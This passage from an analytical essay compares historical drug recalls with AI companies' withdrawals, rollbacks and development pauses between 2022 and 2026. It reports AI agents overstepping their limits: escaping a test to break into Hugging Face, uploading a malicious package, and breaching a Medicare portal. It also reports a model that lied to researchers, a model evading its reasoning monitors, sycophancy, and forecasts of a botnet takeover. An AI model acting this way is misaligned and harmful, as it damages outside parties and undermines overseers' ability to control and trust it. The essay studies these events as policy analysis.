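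Burroughs Wellcome acted fastest, after laboratories had traced deaths to its Sudafed capsules and officials had told the public. Johnson and Johnson was in the same position in 1982. The evidence against Procter and Gamble's Rely was statistical and took longer to accumulate, but the CDC was about to publish it and name the brand. Merck also had statistical evidence against Vioxx, but waited until it could no longer explain that evidence away. The strength of the evidence therefore mattered, but so did who controlled its interpretation. Government scientists made the connection for Rely and Sudafed, while Merck's own researchers offered the reassuring explanation for Vioxx.

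The commercial stakes fit the pattern too. Rely was a tiny part of its maker's sales, and Burroughs Wellcome and Bristol-Myers could move customers to tablets. The companies that refused or delayed had more to lose. This suggests that money influenced the decisions, but the two refusals involved both core products and the weakest evidence of harm, so they do not show that money was decisive. Johnson & Johnson also withdrew Tylenol quickly even though it was an important product.

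The company's decision matched the FDA's opinion in four of the five cases. The FDA wanted Rely off sale and was already treating Sudafed as a murder weapon, while it publicly played down the reports about Gerber and Pepsi. The agency and the companies agreed partly because of persuasion and partly because they were looking at the same evidence. The exception was Vioxx, where Merck acted late but went further than the FDA had asked.

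### Who starts recalls, and which ones people remember

Five prominent cases cannot show how often companies act on their own. Government counts cover far more recalls, but their results differ widely. The FDA had requested about three quarters of the drug recalls that federal auditors examined for 1971, whereas manufacturers had found the fault themselves in nearly all recent device recalls. These figures cover different products, and companies now have to track and report faults much more systematically, so the difference doesn't show that companies have become more conscientious.

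A company may find a fault itself and then wait months to act, as McNeil did with Motrin. The official label usually records who announced a withdrawal, not who pushed for it. In its own history, the CDC writes that the manufacturer "voluntarily" withdrew Rely, without mentioning the FDA's recommendation. A count based on such records would put Rely in the same category as products whose makers had acted alone.

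A larger weakness of these counts is that they include only recalls that happened. A company that learns of a danger and keeps quiet is not counted unless someone exposes it. Suppose 100 companies discover a serious fault, and 20 withdraw the product at once while 80 wait. All 20 prompt withdrawals become public, because the product disappears from the shops. If only 10 of the delays become known, a historian will find 30 cases and conclude that two thirds of companies act promptly, when only one fifth did.

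Rely may also have had a hidden period of this kind. Kohen reports that anecdotal evidence of a link between tampons and toxic shock reached manufacturers as early as 1975, and that they did no research for five years. That account calls for some caution, since nobody had named the syndrome in 1975 and the early complaints would have been hard to interpret. But one woman testified in the Kehm trial that Rely had made her ill in 1979 and that she had promptly told the company. The 32 days from the Minnesota study to the withdrawal cover only the delay after good evidence was available.

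How a case ended also affects whether people remember it. Business schools teach Tylenol, whose brand recovered, far more than Encaprin, whose brand did not. Refusals to halt are remembered more when they were mistakes, because a company that keeps selling a dangerous product leaves victims, lawsuits and newspaper investigations, while one that rightly ignores a false alarm leaves almost nothing to write about. Pepsi's justified refusal is remembered mainly because the hoax was so strange and a camera caught someone doing it. The familiar cases therefore make companies look more willing to halt than they are, and make halting look wiser than it is on average.

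The worst delays can be the hardest to detect because a company may hide them. A.H. Robins made the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many users. According to a 1987 Kansas court opinion that Kohen quotes, Robins neither recalled the device nor warned women about it, even after juries had held the company responsible. The court found that Robins had responded to an early punitive damages award by trying to destroy the evidence of what it knew, and had sent hundreds of documents to a furnace.

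## Products that AI developers have withdrawn, 2022 to 2026

A drug maker recalling a product has to collect it from shops and homes. Most AI models run on computers that the developer controls, and customers use them over the internet, so the developer can withdraw a model from everyone within hours. But if the developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone may have copied them, and the developer can't recall those copies.

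A developer can also choose how much to stop. It can replace a released model with an earlier version (a rollback), switch off a single feature, withhold an unreleased model, or close a whole service. Journalists call all of these a "pause", but they cost the company very different amounts.

### Galactica and Gemini

In November 2022 Meta released a public demonstration of Galactica, a language model trained on scientific papers. Scientists soon showed that it wrote convincing nonsense with invented references, and Meta took the demonstration down within three days. No regulator was involved. Researchers could still download the model, but the demonstration never came back. Meta earned nothing from Galactica, so withdrawing it was easy.

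On 22 February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating pictures of people, about three weeks after launching the image tool. Gemini had been producing historically absurd pictures, such as Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms. The rest of the chatbot stayed available. The pressure came from public ridicule, not from any government. About six months later, in late August, Google began restoring the feature to paying subscribers with a new image model.

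### Cruise's driverless cars

The case most like Tylenol in its sequence of events is that of Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that ran driverless taxis in San Francisco and was expanding to other American cities. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver struck a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision and began pulling the car over, dragging her about 20 feet.

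Cruise kept its taxis running for three weeks. On 24 October California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended its permits for driverless cars with immediate effect, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented information about them. Two days later Cruise halted driverless operations in the rest of the country, although no other state had ordered it to. Similarly, Chicago had ordered Tylenol removed from its shops about three days before the nationwide withdrawal. Both companies extended a mandatory local halt to the whole country, and only the extension was voluntary.

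Before the order, Cruise had left the dragging out of its first public account of the crash. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that employees had tried to show regulators the full video the day after the crash. Internet trouble probably kept some officials from seeing all of it, and nobody from Cruise pointed out the dragging, although many employees knew of it. McNeil had also given the press a wrong answer about cyanide at its plant, but it corrected itself the next morning.

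In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars and stopped its supervised driving too. Cars with human drivers returned to a few cities in 2024, but the driverless service never reopened. General Motors stopped funding Cruise in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. Cruise had no substitute to offer while its taxis were off the road, whereas Tylenol's maker had tablets to sell during its withdrawal. Tylenol's maker could also soon offer a package that customers could inspect, but passengers have no comparable way to check the software in a car.

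### The GPT-4o rollback and retirement

OpenAI needed three days to reverse an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update reached all users on Friday 25 April 2025 and made the model sycophantic. It flattered people and endorsed bad ideas, and users posted the most alarming examples online. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff watched the reactions over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that the update was a mistake. That night they changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

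Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt before the launch that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the company had no formal test for sycophancy, and its other tests and a trial with a small group of users had gone well, so it released the update. It later called this the wrong decision. No official had asked for the rollback, which caused little disruption because a working version was ready and customers lost only an update they had used for a few days.

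Retiring GPT-4o altogether was much harder. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT for product reasons, not safety, when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Many users were upset, and some described losing a friend. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring the model back for paying subscribers. OpenAI removed it again on 13 February 2026, after two weeks' notice, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. With several hundred million users, that could be several hundred thousand people. Thousands signed petitions to keep it.

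By then bereaved families had sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged suicide. OpenAI gave low use as a reason for retiring the model, so the retirement is weak evidence of a withdrawal for safety. But OpenAI faced a difficulty that Johnson and Johnson did not, because the people most attached to GPT-4o wanted it back and may have included some of those it could harm. Tylenol's customers were frightened of the capsules and had mostly stopped buying them before the nationwide withdrawal.

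### Mythos and Fable

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The organisations were to use it for defence, through a programme called Project Glasswing. No order required the restriction. This was a withheld release rather than a withdrawal, because the public lost no access it had previously had.

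The restriction on public access partly ended in June, when Anthropic launched two versions of a newer model: Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and was for general use, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went to the trusted organisations. An Anthropic manager described the launch as "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

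Within days the US government forced both models off the market. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models* explains that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and could use it to look for software flaws and write code to exploit them. The government responded with an export-control directive that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* notes that this covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

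On 12 June Anthropic announced that it had disabled both models for every customer. The directive did not cover Americans, but the company had no way to check its users' nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note to clients, called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls. The withdrawal therefore resulted from the directive, even though it went further than the directive's wording. Anthropic also disputed the reason for the directive, arguing that most of its models could have found the same flaw.

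The government also controlled the models' return. It first let trusted American organisations use Mythos again. On 30 June it lifted the controls, and Fable 5 came back the next day, 19 days after the announcement of its removal. Anthropic had added filters that block harmful requests and had promised the government earlier access to new models. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said officials had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Mythos 5 returned more slowly, and Anthropic was still trying to widen access to it.

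The restored product was slightly worse for some customers. According to RANE's *Anthropic to restore access to Fable 5 AI model* (2026), some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, would be passed from Fable 5 to an older model, Opus 4.8. ITPro's account suggests this was because the new filters sometimes flagged harmless requests as dangerous. Customers had also learned that a model could disappear overnight, and one security executive told ITPro that companies around the world were now wary of depending on such services. Opus 4.8 and the other Claude models had stayed available throughout, so customers could keep working with a weaker model.

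### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, several OpenAI models escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. An internal research model did most of the damage. OpenAI had never sold that model, but the incident tested how quickly a developer would stop its own work. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the dates.

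| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents, models that act on their own, leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 4 and 5 July | The agents' activity causes an outage, and OpenAI opens a security incident |
| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the damaged system; agents find a new way to reach the internet |
| 10 to 12 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's systems |
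| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses an intrusion |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly admits responsibility, having notified Hugging Face |

OpenAI stopped the tests promptly once it recognised the problem, but it had missed an earlier chance to do so. In early July its security team closed a known route to higher access rights, removed exposed login details and rebuilt the damaged system, and the company then resumed testing. The people leading that response did not know the significance of what their colleagues had seen in May, so they secured the system without asking why the agents were attacking it. McNeil's first response to the poisonings, recalling one lot, was also too narrow. But McNeil had no warning before the first deaths, while somebody at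 OpenAI had seen the agents misbehaving about six weeks before they entered Hugging Face.

Altman called the hack "a significant security incident", as Fatimah reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026). OpenAI quarantined the research model's weights and delayed some training. It said the events had not affected customer data or product availability.

However, one of those products, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part. It had reproduced one of the break-in methods and copied some private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI kept selling it to customers. This was defensible, because the models in the test ran with fewer safeguards than customers' versions and Sol was not mainly responsible. A later experiment makes the decision harder to defend. OpenAI imitated the July conditions by giving its models impossible tasks with other servers within reach. Sol probed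 those servers 56% of the time, according to the blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026). Because the test was built to provoke bad behaviour, it does not show how often Sol would behave this way in ordinary use, but it does show that Sol was still capable of it.

The pause in training is harder to date than the intrusion. On 18 August Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that the pause covered some aspects of training. According to the blog post, training resumed on 28 August under stricter rules. If the pause lasted two weeks and ended on that date, it began around 14 August, 26 days after the alert, and was still under way when OpenAI announced it. Some slowing had begun by the first week of August, when a member of OpenAI's technical staff told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research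 to enhance security".

The technology site tbreak reported that the pause applied to reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model is rewarded for successful results, and that OpenAI continued to serve customers. The largest planned training run had no date for resuming. The pause therefore delayed OpenAI's next models while its current ones kept earning money.

### Intrusions by other companies' models

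Anthropic, Meta and Google soon disclosed similar events. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models had entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but that a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model, Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had acted recklessly and discounted signs that the systems were real.

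CNN reported Meta's case in August in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). In September, the Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems. ITPro linked the configuration errors behind incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to a single testing firm, Irregular.

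Nobody has reported that Anthropic, Meta or Google withdrew a released model over these intrusions. The obvious remedy was to fix the tests, since a badly isolated test can give a model internet access whether or not customers are using that model. This reasoning is sound for the configuration error but less so for the recklessness, which a model could also show when working for a customer. It is much less clear than in OpenAI's case how long each company suspended its tests and how soon it told the owners of the systems.

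The disclosures resemble the clusters of car recalls that Mukherjee and colleagues found, in which one company goes first and others follow. Anthropic made its first disclosure nine days after OpenAI's. The later companies may have found it easier to disclose once another company had done so. But OpenAI's announcement also gave them a reason to search their records for something they had not known to look for, so they may not have been withholding anything.

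### Telling the Australian government

OpenAI found an older intrusion through its own search. In June 2026, it had asked one of its internal agents to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, the agent tried another and broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of e-mails and texts that the government released in November.

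The breach happened early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, during a review of billions of test and training runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had seen patient records or personal information.

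The delay was thus 83 days from the breach. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) counts 84 because it starts from 18 June, the American date. That figure is a fair measure of how long the agency did not know about the breach, but OpenAI could not report the breach before learning of it. The delay OpenAI chose was the 29 days or more after its staff recorded the breach.

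OpenAI said it had wanted to give the agencies a detailed account after finishing its investigation, and accepted that it should have shared its early findings sooner. The explanation is plausible but not a good excuse for the delay. The agent had used a flaw that let it run instructions on the server without a password, and a criminal could have done the same. Services Australia could not repair the flaw until somebody pointed it out, and a two-line warning in August would have been enough to start.

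The government was slow too. Services Australia checked the inbox once a day and opened the e-mail about 36 hours after it arrived. Its staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard of it nine days after the e-mail. Acting prime minister Richard Marles had met Altman earlier that month and said that Altman did not mention the breach. The public learned of it around 24 September, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that disclosure had taken far too long, as Kobie reported in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (2026). About two weeks of the public's wait therefore came after OpenAI e-mailed the government, and during that time officials worried that the company would announce the breach before they were ready.

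OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, apologised for the intrusion and the response. OpenAI executive Jason Kwon appeared before Australian lawmakers on 6 October, and the company admitted that it had botched the handling, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026).

Johnson & Johnson acted far more quickly in 1982, but it could not have kept the deaths secret, because it learned of them from a reporter. Its handling of Motrin is a fairer comparison, because few outsiders knew of the fault.

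| Case | Who already knew | Time from the company's knowledge to telling those affected |
|---|---|---|
| Tylenol, 1982 | Press and public | Less than a day for the first lot |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Hugging Face had disclosed an intrusion, but not who was behind it | About 2 days |
| Medicare portal, 2026 | Nobody outside OpenAI | At least 29 days |
| Motrin, 2008–09 | The FDA, but not customers | About 8 months |

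OpenAI dealt with both of its cases in the same summer and under the same management, so a change of leadership or culture cannot explain why one took two days and the other a month. Publicity probably explains some of the difference. Hugging Face was already looking for its intruder and might have traced the attack to OpenAI, while the Australians did not know they had an intruder. Urgency also matters, because the agents in the Hugging Face case were still active when OpenAI caught them, while the Medicare breach was two months old and seemed minor. OpenAI did eventually report a breach that might never have come to light, whereas McNeil's managers had tried hard to avoid such a disclosure with Motrin.

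### Astra and the models OpenAI held back

OpenAI has withheld releases more readily than it has withdrawn products. In July 2025 it postponed a model whose weights it planned to publish, saying it needed more time for safety tests. Caution made particular sense because published weights cannot be recalled. The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety* called the delay indefinite, but the company released the model on 5 August, less than four weeks later.

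The next delay involved a more dangerous model, OpenAI's Astra, which was still in development. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said its tests could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its safety rules. Those rules required OpenAI to slow development until it had suitable safeguards, and it paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. A White House official told Axios that the company had informed the administration voluntarily. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described this as possibly the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber risks.

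OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the announcement. It had not published a release date, so nobody outside the company knows how much the halt delayed the release. OpenAI ended the halt because it judged its new protections sufficient, even though further tests had confirmed that Astra reached the critical level. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists stricter isolation, encryption of stored copies of the model, monitoring of its reasoning, and an alignment test that a model must pass before staff can use it.

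The evidence for these protections is mixed. The launch blog post reports that Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol, and never probed the neighbouring servers in a re-creation of the July incident. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol. But monitoring, one of the main safeguards, had become less reliable just as OpenAI relied on it more. OpenAI found that Astra was better at controlling what its written reasoning revealed and could sometimes evade the monitors when told to try.

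OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages. Selected organisations got it first and paying customers got it within days, but only a small group of trusted testers could use its strongest cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. It said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). In internal tests, the model had disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond the scope of its tasks, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

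The decision was a real but limited sacrifice. The new version was expected to be much better at working without human help, but GPT-6 Astra, then 25 days old, stayed on sale, along with the smaller Sol and Luna versions of GPT-6 that OpenAI had launched the week before. No government is known to have demanded the decision, but OpenAI was under close scrutiny and had published its apology to Australia the same day.

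Reports differed on how final the decision was. Gangwar wrote that OpenAI had cancelled the model, while CBS News implied a postponement in its headline, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Customers had a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by 17 November. The research institute Epoch AI compared it with Anthropic's latest model in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). OpenAI had abandoned one version but went at most seven weeks without an upgrade.

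### What stayed on sale

| Case | What stopped | Time to act | What stayed available | Official pressure | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galactica, 2022 | Public demonstration | Within 3 days of launch | The model, for researchers | None | Never returned |
| Gemini, 2024 | One feature | About 3 weeks from launch | The chatbot and other images | None | New image model after 6 months |
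| Cruise, 2023 | Whole driverless service | 24 days from the crash | Supervised driving, for a few weeks | California's suspension | Driverless service never returned |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | One version | 3 days from release | The previous version | None | Rollback was permanent |
| Mythos Preview, 2026 | General release withheld | Before release | Other Claude models | No order | Safeguarded successor in June |
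| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | Two models | Within days of the launch | Other Claude models | Federal mandate | Fable back after 19 days; Mythos in stages |
| OpenAI's training, 2026 | Some training | Perhaps 26 days from the alert | All products | No order | Most resumed after about 2 weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Release withheld | Before release | Earlier models | No order | Released after 27 days with new safeguards |
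| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Release withheld | Before release | GPT-6 models | No order | Successor by mid-November |

No leading developer of general-purpose AI models has withdrawn its main product without leaving customers a replacement. Among all AI companies, Cruise came closest. It stopped its only important service and offered no replacement, but only after losing its permits in its most important city, and its parent company could rely on its large car business.

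By this standard Johnson and Johnson did not withdraw its main product either, since it kept selling Tylenol tablets. The more important difference is that Tylenol capsules were an established product with millions of regular buyers, and withdrawing them cost the company $100 million. The AI models that developers have voluntarily halted were mostly days old or not yet on sale, so few customers depended on them. GPT-4o was the exception, and when OpenAI first tried to retire it, the company reversed the decision in about a day.

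## Whether AI developers face the conditions that favoured the 1982 withdrawal

Several conditions made Burke's decision in 1982 easier. Laboratories had quickly traced the deaths to one product, which earned a modest part of the company's profit. McNeil could offer tablets instead and blame an outsider for the deaths. It had a new package within ten weeks, and a federal packaging rule soon bound its competitors too. Many customers had already stopped buying Tylenol, so the withdrawal gave up fewer sales.

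Whether an AI developer in late 2026 has the same advantages depends on what it is deciding. It might withdraw a released model after people have seen it do harm, as Johnson & Johnson did with its capsules, or it might stop developing a model because it predicts harm. Pause commitments are mostly about the second decision.

Anthropic made a decision of the second kind in November, when it delayed its next model without taking any product off sale. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that pretraining, the first stage of building a model, would be put off from November until at least January, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic would spend the time on security and on alignment, making a model behave in line with human values and intentions. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training,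 urges AI guardrails* that Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety work and was moving over 100 more, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

McNeil would have done something similar if it had stopped selling capsules before anyone died, because the group's risk manager knew that a member of the public might tamper with a package. Instead, it kept selling them, withdrew them after seven people died, and later reintroduced them.

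### Switching off a model

Anthropic did not have to collect copies from users when it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. Published weights, however, are even harder to withdraw than a drug. Johnson and Johnson recovered about 70% of its Tylenol, which removed a large part of the danger because each bottle could poison only the people who used it. Recovering 70% of the copies of a model's weights would achieve almost nothing, because anyone with a remaining copy can make more. A developer that publishes weights can therefore act only before release, on the basis of predicted harm. Stolen weights are just as hard to withdraw, which is one reason Anthropic is using its delay to tighten security.

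The table compares the two decisions with the conditions of 1982.

| Condition in 1982 | Withdrawing a released model after visible harm | Stopping development over a predicted harm |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths quickly traced to one product | Sometimes | No, because the harm has not happened |
| A modest part of the company | Perhaps for one model, not for a whole family | Current sales continue, but future sales are at risk |
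| A substitute from the same maker | Usually an older model | Current models stay on sale |
| An outsider to blame | Only for misuse | Only for predicted misuse |
| A fix within weeks | Often | Unlikely |
| A rule soon binding competitors | Not yet in the United States | Not yet in the United States |
| Customers already leaving | Little sign of it | No |

### Evidence and blame

Some harms from AI are as easy to trace to a product as the cyanide deaths were. Investigators can use computer logs to connect an intrusion to a particular model, and OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack within about a day of the alert. Other harms are harder to trace, like the heart attacks among people who took Vioxx. If someone dies by suicide after months of talking to a chatbot, it may be impossible to establish what would have happened without it, and the developer can dispute its responsibility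 for years.

The case for stopping development rests on forecasts. Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), acknowledged that the Hugging Face incident had hurt nobody and done minimal economic damage. But he worried that within six to twelve months, a group of equally misaligned but more capable agents might be able to take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Burke had laboratory results and seven deaths, whereas Amodei was extrapolating from a harmless event, and people can reasonably disagree about where it leads.

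*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned, in its October filing to sell shares to the public, that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This is limited evidence of what its executives believe, because companies list risks in such filings partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits. But the warning would make it hard for Anthropic to claim later that it had not foreseen a disaster. Judge Barry thought such foresight could have made Johnson and Johnson criminally liable for further deaths.

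AI developers can sometimes blame an outsider, such as a criminal who tricks a model into helping with a cyberattack. That criminal is a little like the Tylenol poisoner, although the developer also chose the safeguards that failed. No outsider is to blame when a company's own AI agent breaks into somebody's server. Johnson & Johnson took days to respond to the poisonings but months to act on its own manufacturing faults, so AI developers may be slowest to halt when their own systems are at fault.

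### What a halt would cost

If Tylenol capsules were as profitable as the tablets, they earned roughly 5% to 8% of Johnson and Johnson's profits. Anthropic has no comparable income from other products to fall back on, since its business is selling access to its Claude models. It can replace one Claude model with another, as it did in June when Opus 4.8 replaced Fable 5, but it sells nothing else that could replace them all.

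Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the October filing, gives Anthropic's third-quarter 2026 revenue as $16.8 billion and its adjusted operating margin as 11%. That is about $183 million of revenue a day and $1.8 billion of adjusted operating profit for the quarter. If costs stayed the same, ten days without sales would wipe out the quarter's profit. Anthropic has also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing, about twelve years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. To pay for that, it needs rapid growth, which its next models are supposed to provide.

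A temporary halt would not bankrupt it, however. It had $131 billion on hand before its share sale raised another $81 billion. Google is closer to Johnson & Johnson's position, because its parent company earns most of its money from advertising and could operate without its AI models for a while.

Anthropic's managers are also unusually free to accept a loss. As a public benefit corporation, the company must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can elect most of the board, and the founders control 50.1% of the votes on other matters. Outside shareholders who objected to a costly halt could do little about it. But this structure only makes a halt possible, and as with Johnson and Johnson's Credo, someone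 still has to decide to make the sacrifice.

An older model is a good substitute when the problem is confined to a new one. When OpenAI reversed the update that made GPT-4o flatter users, the previous version did not have the fault. But related models may share a fault that comes from how the company trains them, in which case moving customers to an older model leaves some of the danger in place. McNeil had better reason to trust the tablets it offered in place of capsules, because nobody could pull a tablet apart and fill it with cyanide.

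The biggest difference from 1982 is that customers are not leaving. In September 2026, while OpenAI's security failures were in the news, the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because demand for Astra was straining its computers (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the quarter in which it disclosed intrusions by its own models. Mowshowitz considered that growth disappointing, but attributed it mainly to competition and to complaints about the models' quality and data retention.

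In the earlier illustration of Johnson and Johnson's choice, a company that had lost just 10% of its sales would withdraw for commercial reasons only if it put the chance of another death above 68%. AI developers are in a similar or stronger commercial position. Customers seldom leave over a predicted harm before it happens, so a developer considering a pause in development can expect to give up a healthy business.

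Pressure may come from employees instead. Several prominent safety researchers have broken with Anthropic in recent months, Nolan reported, and more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Researchers who can build leading models are scarce and can easily find other jobs. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many recruits chose Anthropic for a particular responsible practice, and that he asked them to tell the companies they had turned down. He said those companies then became much more interested in the practice. Amodei has an interest in this account, but the mechanism is plausible and could push a company towards a halt that its customers have not asked for.

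Investors did not punish Anthropic for its delay, and its shares rose 15.9% to $106.45 on the day of the announcement. This was one day's trading in a company that had been public for eleven days, so it does not show that investors reward caution. Some investors may also have bought the shares because of rumours over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. The company had not confirmed the rumours, and some experts were sceptical.

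### Fixes and rules

McNeil's repair was simple, and customers could check it by looking for a broken seal. Developers have sometimes repaired released models about as quickly as McNeil repaired its packaging. Fable 5 returned with new filters after 19 days, and OpenAI finished its new protections for Astra in 27 days.

Nobody expects the problem behind the development pauses to be solved in that time. In his September essay, Amodei thought an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. The forecaster Eli Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project think making the risk very small would take many years (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Anthropic will extend its delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, but it is unclear what would satisfy it. The company admits in its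 *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has become dangerous or which precautions would then be enough.

Customers cannot inspect a model for misalignment the way they could inspect a seal. As a substitute, Amodei proposes giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, so that they can check whether a company is keeping its promises. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, whom he compares to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

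In late November, American AI developers faced no equivalent of the FDA's packaging rule. Amodei was still proposing the outline of a law that would require testing and let the government block companies from releasing dangerous models, or from training or using them internally. The packaging rule applied to everyone who sold painkillers in the United States. A national AI law would do less, because Congress cannot tell a Chinese company when to stop training.

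Officials have some power to remove a model, as the export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed in June. But export-control law restricts who may receive a technology and was not written for safety recalls. The European Union's AI Act goes further by allowing the European Commission to require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, with fines for refusal. Under the Act's original timetable, the Commission could use these powers from August 2026.

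### What the developers have promised

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, made a fairly clear commitment to pause. It sorted models into safety levels and required precautions for each. If the company's models advanced beyond what its precautions could handle, it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted by PC Gamer. The commitment did not depend on what other companies did.

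The company kept that commitment in its October 2024 revision but made the tests and precautions less specific. It dropped the commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, calls the rewrite the policy's most significant update so far. According to Firstpost, Anthropic attributed the change to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

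The current version, which took effect on 8 July 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations are stricter, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix sets out how its promises about "highly capable" models depend on competitors. These are chiefly models that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress.

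| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | To match or exceed their precautions, delaying if necessary |
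| A competitor adopts a much better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | A significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay |
| Competitors are close behind or ahead, and some are careless | No specific promise to delay |

The last row is not in the appendix but follows from the other three. It also describes the most likely situation. Amodei says American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence that nobody else is close. After the summer's intrusions, it could hardly have strong evidence that every competitor was safe either. The policy therefore does promise to delay, but only in circumstances that may never occur.

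In April Anthropic added that it might pause even where the appendix does not require it, and the current text says it would "strongly consider" doing so. If a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies are creating the danger anyway, the board and the trust must now approve the risk assessment, as well as the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy.

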